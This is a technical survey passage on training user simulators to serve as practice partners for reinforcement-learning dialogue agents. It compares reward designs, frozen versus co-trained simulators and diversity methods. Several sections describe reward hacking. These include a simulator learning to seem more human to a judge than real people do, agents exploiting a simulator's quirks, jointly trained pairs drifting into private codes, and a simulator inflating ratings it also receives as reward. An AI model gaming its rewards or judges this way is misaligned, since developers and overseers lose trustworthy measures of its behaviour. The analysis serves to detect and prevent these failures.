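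According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, simulators trained only to imitate human messages sound natural but are extremely poor at carrying out an assigned task. The paper's simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts as one of these models and then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward that balances faithfulness to the task with naturalness.

### Turing rewards

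In a Turing test, an evaluator tries to tell a machine's replies from a person's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, turned this into a reward. A large language model, the judge, reads a user's earlier messages and the current conversation, then compares the real user's next message with one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is

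$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A tie scores 4 and receives a reward of 0.5, while any score of 5 or more receives 0.67. The reward is capped because early experiments produced reward hacking, in which the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than real people did.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way and compared it with two others that started from the same imitation training. One had no further training, and the other was rewarded for saying roughly what the real user had said. They asked 360 people to pick out the real user's message, collecting 600 judgements for each model on each kind of text. The table shows how often people picked the simulator's message instead.

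| Training | Chats with AI assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

People chose the simulator's message over the real one 57% of the time (95% interval 52% to 62%), significantly more often than the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. The simulator may therefore have moved towards what readers expect a typical user to write, and away from the odder things that real users write.

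The simulator in this experiment wrote single messages in recorded conversations, so it could not learn from the reward to pursue a goal over several turns. Without further training, it also scored better than the other two on messages from task-oriented dialogues, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it could complete the tasks. A Turing reward also can't replace a check of the goal. A simulator whose goal is Japanese food can sound human when it writes "somewhere relaxed," even if only its partner knows what the phrase means.

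### Comparing whole conversations

A simulator can sound human in every message and still make decisions that people wouldn't. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with customer-service conversations from a mobile app, where the merchant wanted the customer's contact details. Real customers gave their details in 51% of the test conversations. Commercial language models playing the same customers did so between 6% and 80% of the time. A model that had learned only by imitating customers did so 12% of the time, although people comparing its conversations with real ones identified the real customer in only 62% of cases.

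Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded the simulator for following the course of a matching human conversation. Each customer turn has an intent score, an estimate of how committed the customer is. A language model estimated these scores for the recorded conversations, and the simulator produces its own as it talks to a fixed assistant. The reward for a whole conversation is

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{final}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{path}}$$

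R_format checks that the output has the required structure. R_final is 1 if the last intent score matches the human customer's and 0 otherwise. R_path compares the whole sequence of scores:

$$R_{\text{path}} = \eta\,\exp\!\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|T' - T|}{T}\right]$$

T and T′ are the lengths of the human and simulated conversations, α and β are weights, and η lowers the reward for a nearly constant sequence. D is the total difference between the two sequences after dynamic time warping, which can match one turn to several so that a slower conversation isn't penalised at every step.

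Suppose the human scores were 2, 3, 4 and the simulator's were 2, 2, 3, 4. Both of the simulator's 2s match the human 2, so D is 0. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the extra turn lowers the exponential only to about 0.85. If the simulator's scores had been 2, 2, 2, D would be 3 and the exponential about 0.37, before the reduction for a constant sequence.

The training method also uses the warped match to assign credit within a conversation. Turns that precede large differences from the human path receive less reinforcement if the conversation did well overall, and a stronger penalty if it did badly.

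With this training, the simulator gave its contact details in 50.5% of conversations. Its decision matched the real customer's in 79% of all conversations, compared with 58% for the best untrained model. People could no longer tell its conversations from real ones, identifying the real customer 49.5% of the time. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the path reward. Removing that reward lowered the match with real decisions from 79.0% to 77.4%, while removing reinforcement learning lowered it to 57.6%.

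This reward has a clear advantage for joint training because the simulator earns more by refusing an offer that the real customer refused. But the recorded customer was responding to a particular assistant. If a better agent found a restaurant that the customer would have liked, the simulator would still earn more by refusing it. Chen and colleagues limited this problem by using the assistant that the merchants had deployed, and left training agents against the simulator to future work.

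The simulator played the customer in a comparison of seven assistants, and people played the customer in 100 of the same situations. The simulator and human rankings of the assistants, based on how often the customer left contact details, agreed closely (rank correlation 0.955). This supports using the simulator to compare assistants that it didn't help train.

### Rewarding a customer who resists

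An agent can learn to exploit a simulator that gives in too easily. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to reason privately before each message. The simulator infers the agent's goal, reviews its own concerns and plans a response. It then updates its levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation, and adjusts its tone.

The reward has two parts. The first comes from simple rules that check the format and penalise reasoning that is too short. The second is the average of four scores from a language model, which rates the message's consistency with the character, the quality of the reasoning, the agreement between the reasoning and the message, and strategy. The strategy score rewards the simulator for spotting a trap and taking the initiative. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 220 examples in which an agent used tactics such as false urgency.

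On these examples, supervised training raised the overall score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 51.4 to 58.0, and reinforcement learning then added a smaller gain, to 61.6. In a human comparison with DeepSeek-R1 on the same kind of example, a larger version won 168 times and lost 42. Over whole ordinary conversations, however, it won 44 and lost 48, so the training seems to have improved resistance to manipulation more than general realism.

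Zhang and colleagues also trained sales and hiring agents against the simulator. These agents did better than those trained with DeepSeek-R1 as the user, especially with assertive customers on a budget. This benefit is plausible because an agent can't close a deal with such a simulator by pressure alone. But real customers sometimes fall for false urgency, so a reward that always favours a clever counterattack will train the simulator to negotiate better than most of the people the agent will meet.

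### MIMESIS: a realistic simulator, then a frozen one

Phan and colleagues combined many of these ideas in MIMESIS, the simulator they freeze before the agent starts to learn. They also ran the most detailed test of whether its realism helps an agent.

The simulator first learned to predict the user's next message in 21.2 million examples from 62 text datasets. It then trained on 2,155 conversations whose participants had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. From these reports it learned to write a private thought before each message. Finally, it trained with reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once, each with its own reward. Most of the tasks came from existing tests of conversation, social behaviour, role play and judgement.

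The new task was to behave like a difficult customer. Phan and colleagues had a language model look for uncooperative behaviour in the 2,155 conversations and group the results into 13 types. The most common was judging a reply by a standard the user had never stated, which made up 41% of the cases. Others were adding requirements late, declining to answer a question, and contradicting an earlier statement. In practice conversations with a fixed support agent, the simulator had to show one assigned behaviour, except in a third of the cases, where it had none. The reward was

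$$r = \frac{2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c}{5}$$

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Here e measures whether the behaviour appeared, p whether it came at a suitable moment, n whether the conversation sounded natural, and c whether it stayed consistent with the task. The reward was halved if the simulator described the behaviour instead of showing it, as in "as a frustrated customer, I will now...".

Consistency with the task has so little weight that a simulator scoring 0 on it and 1 on everything else would still earn 0.9. This reward alone would therefore do little to stop the simulator from changing its goal. In practice, consistency barely changed during training. The simulator also stayed cooperative when it had no difficult behaviour to show.

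MIMESIS simulated a customer about as hard to serve as a real one. Across τ-bench tasks grouped by difficulty, an agent's success rate with MIMESIS differed from its rate with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer.

### What the agent learned from it

Phan and colleagues then trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter agent against either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS, using the same learning method. They tested the agents in eight environments with nine other simulators that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS had a higher mean score (29.54 versus 26.10) and did better with all nine simulators.

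Adding a form of coaching raised the mean to 31.09. After each of the agent's replies, MIMESIS writes a private thought and its next message. A coaching model reads both and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. If the simulated customer privately regretted that the agent hadn't asked about the area, the note might suggest asking before booking. The agent then computes the probability of each word in its original reply twice, once with the note and once without. Let Δ be the difference between the two log-probabilities. The word receives the weight

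$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

With β at 5, as in the experiment, a word with Δ of 0.3 has a weight of 0.82, and one with Δ of −0.3 has a weight of 0.18. A small extra term in the training loss makes each word more probable in proportion to its weight. This gives the agent feedback on individual words, while the task reward gives only one number for a turn or a conversation. After training, the agent sees no notes or private thoughts.

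The averages over the nine test simulators hide large differences between environments. The table shows the overall score and the scores for three of the environments the agents had trained in.

| | Untrained agent | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 18.49 | 26.10 | 29.54 | 31.09 |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 2.36 | 14.14 | 15.55 | 14.28 |
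| Travel planning | 6.44 | 13.28 | 13.80 | 17.37 |
| FunctionGym | 1.00 | 6.27 | 20.51 | 16.95 |

On customer-service tasks, which are closest to the restaurant booking, MIMESIS added only 1.4 points, and coaching removed most of that gain. The published scores include no repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Coaching was clearly more useful for travel planning.

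The learning method mattered about as much as the simulator. Phan and colleagues trained another agent against MIMESIS with InfoPO, which credits turns in which the agent gained information. This agent averaged 26.65, barely above the one trained with GPT-5.5. All these tests used simulated users, so they show that the benefits carry over to other simulated users, but not whether they carry over to people.

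### A simulator that also rates the agent

MIMESIS uses private thoughts for coaching, but a simulator can also supply the agent's reward directly. In Naous and colleagues' method, the simulator privately evaluates each reply. The evaluation contains a thought, a rating that serves as the reward, a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instructions, a reaction such as criticism or praise, and a few words of feedback. The simulator learned to produce these evaluations by supervised training on about 130,000 real conversations that Gemini 3.1 Pro had annotated with them.

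Naous and colleagues also compared the ratings with those of people who had taken part in 909 conversations about mathematics or writing. The rank correlations were 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the size of the simulator, and 0.24 to 0.34 for ordinary models told to play a user.

They then trained a small assistant with different simulators and reward sources and measured the share of requirements it met on a separate set of real requests.

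| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Model told to play a user | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Model told to play a user | Its own rating | 40.5% |
| Simulator trained to evaluate | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Simulator trained to evaluate | Its own rating | 41.4% |

The last two results differ by less than repeated tests of the same assistant do, so the simulator's rating worked about as well as an outside judge's.

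This works because the simulator has no stake in the rating. Suppose a developer instead trained both parties together and used the rating k as a shared reward. The simulator chooses the rating itself, with probability μ(k | c) after conversation c, so its update would include the term

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\omega \log \mu_\omega(k \mid c)\,(k - \bar{k})\big]$$

where k̄ is the average rating. This makes every above-average rating more probable, whatever the agent did to earn it. If four conversations received ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, GRPO would give the last one a positive advantage, and the simulator would become more likely to give a 4 next time. Ratings would drift upwards until every conversation received a 5. At that point all the advantages would be 0, and the agent would stop learning.

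A simulator rewarded according to the rating has an incentive to raise it. This follows directly from the update rule, though no experiment seems to have measured the effect. A developer could leave the rating out of the simulator's update, or reward the simulator for matching ratings that people gave. With either change, a simulator that still shared in the rating could raise it by making easier requests, so it is safer to keep the rating out of the simulator's reward altogether.

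### Fooled judges, rare customers and useful failures

Every realism reward depends on a judge that recognises human behaviour, and a simulator can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their cap on the reward addresses only part of the problem. They also tested their simulator with a different judging model and with people, which is the best available check. The choice of judge makes a large difference. People could not tell TRACER's conversations from real ones, but a language model told MIMESIS's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

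If the simulator learns to fool the judge, it does less harm when the simulator and agent have separate rewards than when they share one. The simulator may pick up odd habits that score well, but its reward doesn't specifically favour habits that make the agent's task easier. Some might do so by accident, for example if the judge favoured long, detailed messages.

Rewarding realism can also stop a simulator from imitating unusual customers. As in the city-centre example, a judge that scores one conversation at a time favours whatever most people do. If 5% of customers change their minds after the booking, a simulator that never does so will still seem realistic in every conversation, and the agent won't learn to handle customers who do. Two good solutions are to assign rare behaviours deliberately, as Phan and colleagues did, and to vary the simulators themselves.

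It is difficult to keep the simulator from exaggerating a customer's traits. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants to exchange a desk lamp and is reluctant to share information unless necessary. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. The larger version of MIMESIS kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer, while the smaller version hesitated and then cooperated. An agent fails whatever it does with a customer who keeps refusing, so it learns nothing about reassuring someone who is merely cautious.

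Realistic customers lower the agent's success rate even when they behave reasonably, which may look like a step backwards. But some failures are useful, because with GRPO the task reward teaches the agent nothing when a whole group of attempts succeeds or fails. For groups of eight attempts with success probability p, the chance of this is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

If every task were equally hard, 25% of the groups would be wasted at a success rate of 84%, which is about what GPT-5.5's agent achieved on τ-bench with the easiest simulators. With real people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time, and at that rate only 3% of the groups would be wasted. At a 5% success rate, 66% would be wasted, so making the simulated customer ever more difficult doesn't help either.

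A low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. When two general-purpose Qwen models played the customer, the agent succeeded about 15 percentage points less often than it did with people. It matters whether the agent could have avoided the failure. The agent can learn to ask for the area when a customer leaves it out, as people do, but asking won't help if the simulator has stopped following its instruction to look for somewhere in the city centre. A reward for realism therefore needs to be combined with a reward for following instructions.

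## Changing whom the agent practises with

An agent that practises with only one simulator can learn to rely on that simulator's habits, however well a developer designs the simulator's reward. A private code raises the agent's reward only if its partner shares it, so changing partners between conversations can make the code useless.

The three-word restaurant game shows the effect. Suppose pretraining gives each simulator a 40% chance of using ordinary English and a 12% chance of using each of the other five codes. The developer freezes several simulators, and the agent practises with them in random order without knowing which it is talking to. For each word, the agent does best to book the cuisine that most of its partners mean by it. The table gives average results.

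| Number of simulators | Success in practice | Success with a human customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 52% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% |
| 10 | 55% | 77% |
| 100 | 52% | Over 99% |

On average, 52% of simulators use a given word in its ordinary sense, because 40% speak English and another 12% swap only the meanings of the other two words. Each of the two wrong meanings is used by 24%. With three simulators, a wrong meaning can easily be the most common, but with 100 the ordinary meaning almost always is. The practice score falls as the agent becomes more useful to people, so a developer who picked the agent with the highest practice score would pick the one least useful to people.

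Variety helps here only because the simulators are biased towards English. If all six codes were equally likely, the agent would succeed with 33% of human customers however many partners it had. Variety also helps only if the agent can't recognise its partner. Real simulators differ in style and message length, so an agent could learn a separate code for each one. It would then succeed every time during training but still misunderstand a new partner.

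A population that learns along with the agent can drift as a group. In the two-word game, let u_k be the probability that simulator k uses the human word for its goal, ū the average over all simulators, and v the probability that the agent gives a word its human meaning. If each simulator learns from its own conversations with the agent, the gradients are

$$\text{agent: } 2\bar{u} - 1, \qquad \text{each simulator: } 2v - 1$$

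An agent that starts at 0.7 and trains with a single simulator at 0.2 ends up reversing both words. Adding two simulators at 0.8 brings the simulators' average, ū, to 0.6, so every probability rises and the whole group learns the human meanings. But if all three simulators start at 0.2, they and the agent learn the reversed meanings, and a cross-play test within the group would not reveal this.

### Freezing, sampling and temperature

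Freezing the simulator, as Phan and colleagues do, is the easiest way to stop two-sided drift, but the agent can still exploit the simulator's faults. The essay *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* warns that reinforcement learning pushes the agent to exploit any unrealistic feature of a simulator. For example, if some phrase makes the simulator cooperate, the agent will find it with enough training, even if people would ignore the phrase.

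A frozen simulator is harder to exploit if its replies vary. Liu and Lane sampled their simulator's actions for this reason, though only during evaluation. In a language model, a setting called temperature controls how much the choice of words varies. If the model gives the next word x a probability p(x), sampling at temperature T changes it to

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/T}}$$

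Suppose a simulator answers the agent's offer with "yes" 70% of the time, "no" 20% and "maybe" 10%. At a sampling temperature of 1, these rates hold, so an agent that always expects "yes" is wrong in three conversations out of ten. At 0.1, the simulator says "yes" more than 99.99% of the time, so the agent can safely stop preparing for the other answers.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter agent while the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the more predictable customer (temperature 0.1) earned higher rewards and improved faster. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench with two simulators, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1.

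With DeepSeek, the low-temperature agent kept its high scores throughout. With GPT-4.1, its score on the retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent, which had evidently learned habits that worked only with DeepSeek. Because the simulator was not trained, this was exploitation rather than co-adaptation. The experiment appears to compare only one training run at each temperature, and neither test used people.

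Raising the temperature can only bring out replies that are already fairly likely under the simulator. If the simulator states its whole goal at once in 95% of conversations at a temperature of 1, the agent will still rarely need to ask a question when the temperature is raised. Much higher temperatures also produce incoherent sentences. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the narrow range of language models' outputs partly to training on human ratings, because raters systematically prefer familiar text. A model that has learned to give typical answers will tend to play a typical customer, even when its wording varies.

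The method of the same name asks the model to write out several possible replies with a probability for each, then draws one. A simulator might list "Japanese food, in the centre", "something nice, please" and "what do you recommend?", which differ in more than wording. Yu and colleagues used the method to vary a frozen simulator. The agent's success with simulators it hadn't trained with rose by up to 9% compared with ordinary training against one simulator.

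### Several partners, and older versions of the same one

A developer can also rotate between different simulators. This gives more variety than temperature does if the simulators behave differently, but two language models trained on similar data may share faults. Size does not reliably predict which simulator makes the better partner. In an exploratory study, Bao and colleagues trained agents with the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as simulators. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. A cross-play test at a single point in training could therefore give the wrong impression.

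In joint training, older versions of each party can serve as extra partners at little cost. Suppose the simulator has developed a code that saves two turns, each with a penalty of 1. An older agent doesn't know the code and makes the wrong booking, which costs 30 under Takanobu's global reward. If a share ρ of the simulator's conversations are with older agents and it can't tell which version it is talking to, the code raises its average reward only when

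$$2(1-\rho) > 30\rho, \qquad \text{or } \rho < 6.25\%$$

Using an older agent in one conversation out of ten would be enough to stop this code from raising the average reward, provided that the older agent predates the code. If the developer keeps only the last few versions, all of them may already respond to it, so the pool should always include the agent from before joint training. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained their negotiators partly with older partners, which may help explain why those negotiators worked well with outsiders.

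Yu and colleagues went further and trained a population of simulators along with the agent. They argue that training against one language model fails because of "simulator collapse", in which the simulator keeps returning to its most likely behaviour and the agent learns a narrow strategy that exploits it. With a population, the agent can't specialise in any one simulator, and because the simulators also learn, their weaknesses change during training.

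The tests used customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, conversations about donating to charity, and CooperBench, a test of cooperation. Training with a population raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14% over training with a single simulator, compared with up to 9% for verbalized sampling. A study with real users found a similar gain. The agents also kept a wider range of strategies. This is the best evidence so far that training the simulators can help people and not just the simulator and agent, although the 14% and 9% figures are best cases, not averages.

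How well a population prevents private conventions depends on the simulators' rewards. If every simulator is rewarded when the agent succeeds, they all gain by making the agent's task easier and can all learn the same shortcut, such as stating the whole goal at once. A population then protects against one simulator's quirks but not against a shortcut they all share. Rewarding the simulators only for following instructions and behaving realistically would reduce this risk.

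### Other-play

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, creates variety without training extra partners. It starts from the symmetries of a game, meaning the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In every practice round, the developer draws a random relabelling φ from the set Φ of all symmetries and applies it to one player. The players then learn as usual, so they maximise

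$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where J is the expected reward and π₁ and π₂ are the two policies.

In the game with ten levers, the nine levers worth 1 point each are interchangeable. If both players settle on the same one of these, the relabelling moves one player to a random lever among the nine, so they match only one time in nine. The tenth lever is the only one worth 0.9 points, so the relabelling never moves it. Players trained with other-play therefore choose it and score 0.9 every time, with their training partner and with players from other runs.

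Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. When paired with independently trained partners, agents trained this way scored higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play. They also did better with human players in a preliminary test.

Other-play can't be applied directly to language, because it would remove English along with the private codes. In the three-word game, the reward doesn't depend on which word the simulator uses, so all six relabellings are symmetries. The agent would receive "Japanese" equally often for each of the three cuisines and could only guess which was meant. One option in the lever game is distinguished by its payoff, whereas ordinary English stands out only because people already use it.

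A developer could still vary the order and wording of messages without changing what they mean to people. Suppose the simulator signals that it wants Japanese food by mentioning the area before the date, and Italian food by mentioning it after. If software randomly reorders these details before the agent reads them, the order no longer signals the cuisine, but the request keeps its meaning. A fixed model that rewords each message could similarly prevent the choice between "a table in the centre" and "somewhere central" from acting as a signal. Hu and colleagues did not test these methods, and careless rewording could change the request itself.

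### Customers who leave things out

Varying what simulated customers do is more useful than varying how they word it. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes a simulator that can ask for services that don't exist, go off topic, become impatient, or send incomplete messages. Agents performed significantly worse with these customers on MultiWOZ and τ-bench. The simulator still provides everything needed to complete the task, so missing information doesn't explain the agents' failures.

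A drop in test scores doesn't show that practising with such customers would help. Bao and colleagues tested whether it does, using their masked replies, in which random sentences don't reach the agent. The table shows success rates for agents with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on retail tasks from τ²-Bench or on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions.

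| Customer in training | τ²-Bench, full replies | τ²-Bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Practice with masked replies did not make the agents better at handling them. On τ²-Bench, agents trained with masked replies did slightly worse than the agent trained with full replies when tested with masked replies, and 7 to 9 points worse when tested with full ones. On ToolWOZ, the best gain was about 3 points, which is within the variation between runs, since three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. Mixing mask rates or raising them gradually also produced no gain beyond this variation.

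Asking more questions did not reliably help the agents. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a masked turn, but success changed by only +1.9 points for the untrained agent and −1.2 points for the one trained with full replies. When Bao and colleagues went back to points where information had been lost, one request at the right moment recovered far more than asking whenever something was masked.

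They suspected that GRPO was failing to teach the agent which questions helped, because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Their alternative, called STAGPO, has the agent write a hidden note before each action about what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Software compares turns from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation. Turn t of attempt i receives the advantage

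$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{G_{i,t} - \bar{G}}{\sigma},\; \pm 3\right), \qquad G_{i,t} = \gamma^{T_i - t} R_i$$

A_i is GRPO's advantage for the whole conversation, R_i its final reward and T_i its length. Ḡ is the average of G over matching turns, σ is the spread of rewards for the task, and ω is 1. With γ at 0.95, a turn gets more credit if success follows quickly. Suppose two attempts reach a point where the agent knows the cuisine but not the area. If the agent asks for the area in one attempt and succeeds, but repeats a failed search in the other and fails, the question gets extra credit and the search loses some.

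The 4-billion-parameter agent, trained and tested on ToolWOZ with 40% masking, scored 81.5% with STAGPO, 74.8% with GRPO and 77.9% with InfoPO. A smaller agent scored 76.8%, 72.0% and 74.0%, respectively. STAGPO scored highest at all three mask rates for both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but most of the individual gaps are within the variation between runs. STAGPO training also began with a short round of imitation on 33 of the model's own dialogues, which the GRPO agents didn't have. Even so, an agent trained on full replies with STAGPO handled masked replies at least as well as one trained on masked replies with GRPO. A difficult partner evidently helps only if the learning method can identify which of the agent's responses to the difficulty worked.

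### Simulators that aim for the right difficulty

A fixed amount of difficulty suits an agent only for part of its training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained a simulator to keep adjusting it. Their simulator writes tasks for the agent and doesn't play a customer in conversation, but its reward would suit a user simulator too. If the agent succeeds in a share p̂ of a batch of tasks, the simulator's reward is

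$$R_{\text{sim}} = \exp\!\big[-\beta\,(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\big]$$

The simulator's reward is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, so making tasks trivially easy or impossible doesn't increase it. In a restaurant task, this would also remove much of the incentive to develop a private code, because the simulator would earn a low reward if the pair always succeeded.

Each round of training has three steps:

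1. The simulator writes a batch of tasks, and the agent attempts them and learns from its own successes and failures with GRPO.
2. The simulator learns to imitate its own best batches, with more weight on those that earned it a higher reward. It ignores any batch on which the agent's success rate was outside 40% to 60%.
3. Usable attempts and tasks join two growing collections of training data, one for each party.

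A penalty also keeps the simulator close to its original version.

The choice of 50% comes from a simple calculation. With a reward of 1 or 0, a success probability p and a baseline equal to p, the average squared size of the policy-gradient update is roughly proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest at p = 0.5. Guo and colleagues conclude that tasks of middling difficulty carry the strongest learning signal.

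However, a large update isn't always useful. Suppose the customer wants either Japanese or Italian food, each half the time, and refuses to say which. The agent has to guess, so it succeeds in 50% of conversations and the simulator earns the maximum reward. The updates are large, but they average out to zero because nothing the agent does changes its chance of success. A simulator trained on this reward alone could therefore learn to be arbitrary instead of challenging.

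With GenEnv, the agent's success rate on the simulator's tasks rose from 13.8% to between 40% and 60%, and stayed there for most of training. The average length of the answers the tasks called for grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth round, which suggests that the tasks became harder. An agent with 7 billion parameters raised its average score over five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6, but its score on TravelPlanner, the closest of the five to a booking task, rose only from 14.3 to 16.6. The full method also did 12.3% better than a version whose simulator wrote new tasks without learning from the agent's results, so aiming for the right difficulty helped. But none of these tests involved a conversation with a customer.

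Tasks that a model writes for itself can also be wrong. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training with one model that proposes tasks and another that solves them. They argue that stability depends on both the rewards and a filter that decides which proposed tasks enter training. For a user simulator, such a filter could reject any conversation in which the customer contradicted the user goal or made it impossible to achieve.

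A simulator rewarded for keeping the agent's success rate at 50% has a goal that real customers don't have. As the agent improves, the simulator has to become harder to serve, and may end up refusing to give its name or changing its mind after every offer. A developer could limit this by allowing the simulator to vary only in ways that real customers do, such as how much they say in their first message.

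### A supervisor that edits the simulator

EAU, the method of Cai and colleagues, does not train the simulator on the dialogue agent's success. A coding agent supervises training and makes most of its changes through a list of settings, such as how many facts the simulator reveals in one reply. It can make the task harder only after the dialogue agent's recent success rate reaches 80%. This rule blocked four early attempts to change the maximum number of turns.

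EAU also mixes two kinds of simulated customer, using a rule-based simulator with probability ε and a language model otherwise. The rules give precise control over what the customer reveals, while the language model makes the conversation more natural. On ColBench, the share of fully successful tasks was 0.213 with ε at 0.5, 0.200 with the language model alone and 0.177 with rules alone. Repeated tests of the same agent had standard deviations of up to 0.044, so the mixture's advantage could be due to chance. The supervisor could have changed ε, but left it at 0.5 in both runs that Cai and colleagues analysed in detail.

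An edit can easily make the simulator too helpful, as happened in those two runs. When the supervisor let the simulator reveal three facts at a time instead of one, the simulator gave away the reference solution in replies of 837 characters. When the simulator started volunteering information twice as often, success rose, but the share of turns in which the agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The supervisor reversed both changes. A shared reward would have reinforced the second change because it would have counted only the rise in success.

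The supervisor also made edits unrelated to the simulator's behaviour, such as finding and repairing a faulty counter that had blocked 41% of conversations. It also withdrew three of its own explanations for changes in the score. With a simpler supervisor, which lacked the rule-based user and the detailed instructions for making changes during a run, the system reached 0.207 on ColBench, compared with 0.600 for the full version.

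These gains don't seem to depend on a single training partner. By default, the agent trained with a fine-tuned simulator of 8 billion parameters, but GPT-4o-mini played the user in the tests. The improvement was much smaller on τ²-Bench, where EAU averaged 21.5%, compared with 18.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and scored below InfoPO on retail tasks.

### Cost and remaining risks

These methods can be combined, but they differ widely in cost and in the problems they leave unsolved.

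| Method | Extra cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing one simulator | None | The agent exploits its habits |
| Higher temperature | None | Replies vary in wording but not in behaviour |
| Verbalized sampling | Longer output for each customer message | The listed replies may all be unrealistic |
| Rotating fixed simulators | Running several models | The simulators share a fault, or the agent learns to recognise each one |
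| Keeping older versions | Storage | Every saved version already knows the code |
| Training a population | Training and storing several models | All the simulators drift together |
| Aiming for 50% success | Training the simulator | Tasks become arbitrary or unrealistic |
| A supervising model | The supervisor's own use and repeated runs | An edit leaks information |

Larger simulators cost more per conversation, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of conversations. *UserRL* (2025) found that a strong simulator such as GPT-4o helped training, but the open-weight Qwen3-32B was a cheaper alternative. Cai and colleagues allowed up to five training runs per experiment, including restarts, and did not match total computation across the methods they compared. The same money might have paid for many more practice conversations with a simpler method.

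A developer who trains an agent with every available simulator also has none left for a cross-play test. Zeng and colleagues' main result illustrates the problem. Their agent succeeded in 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The main run used a temperature of 1.0, a setting that had held up better with GPT-4.1, so much of the gain probably carries over to other simulators. To measure how much, a developer would have to keep at least one simulator out of training, preferably one from a different model family.
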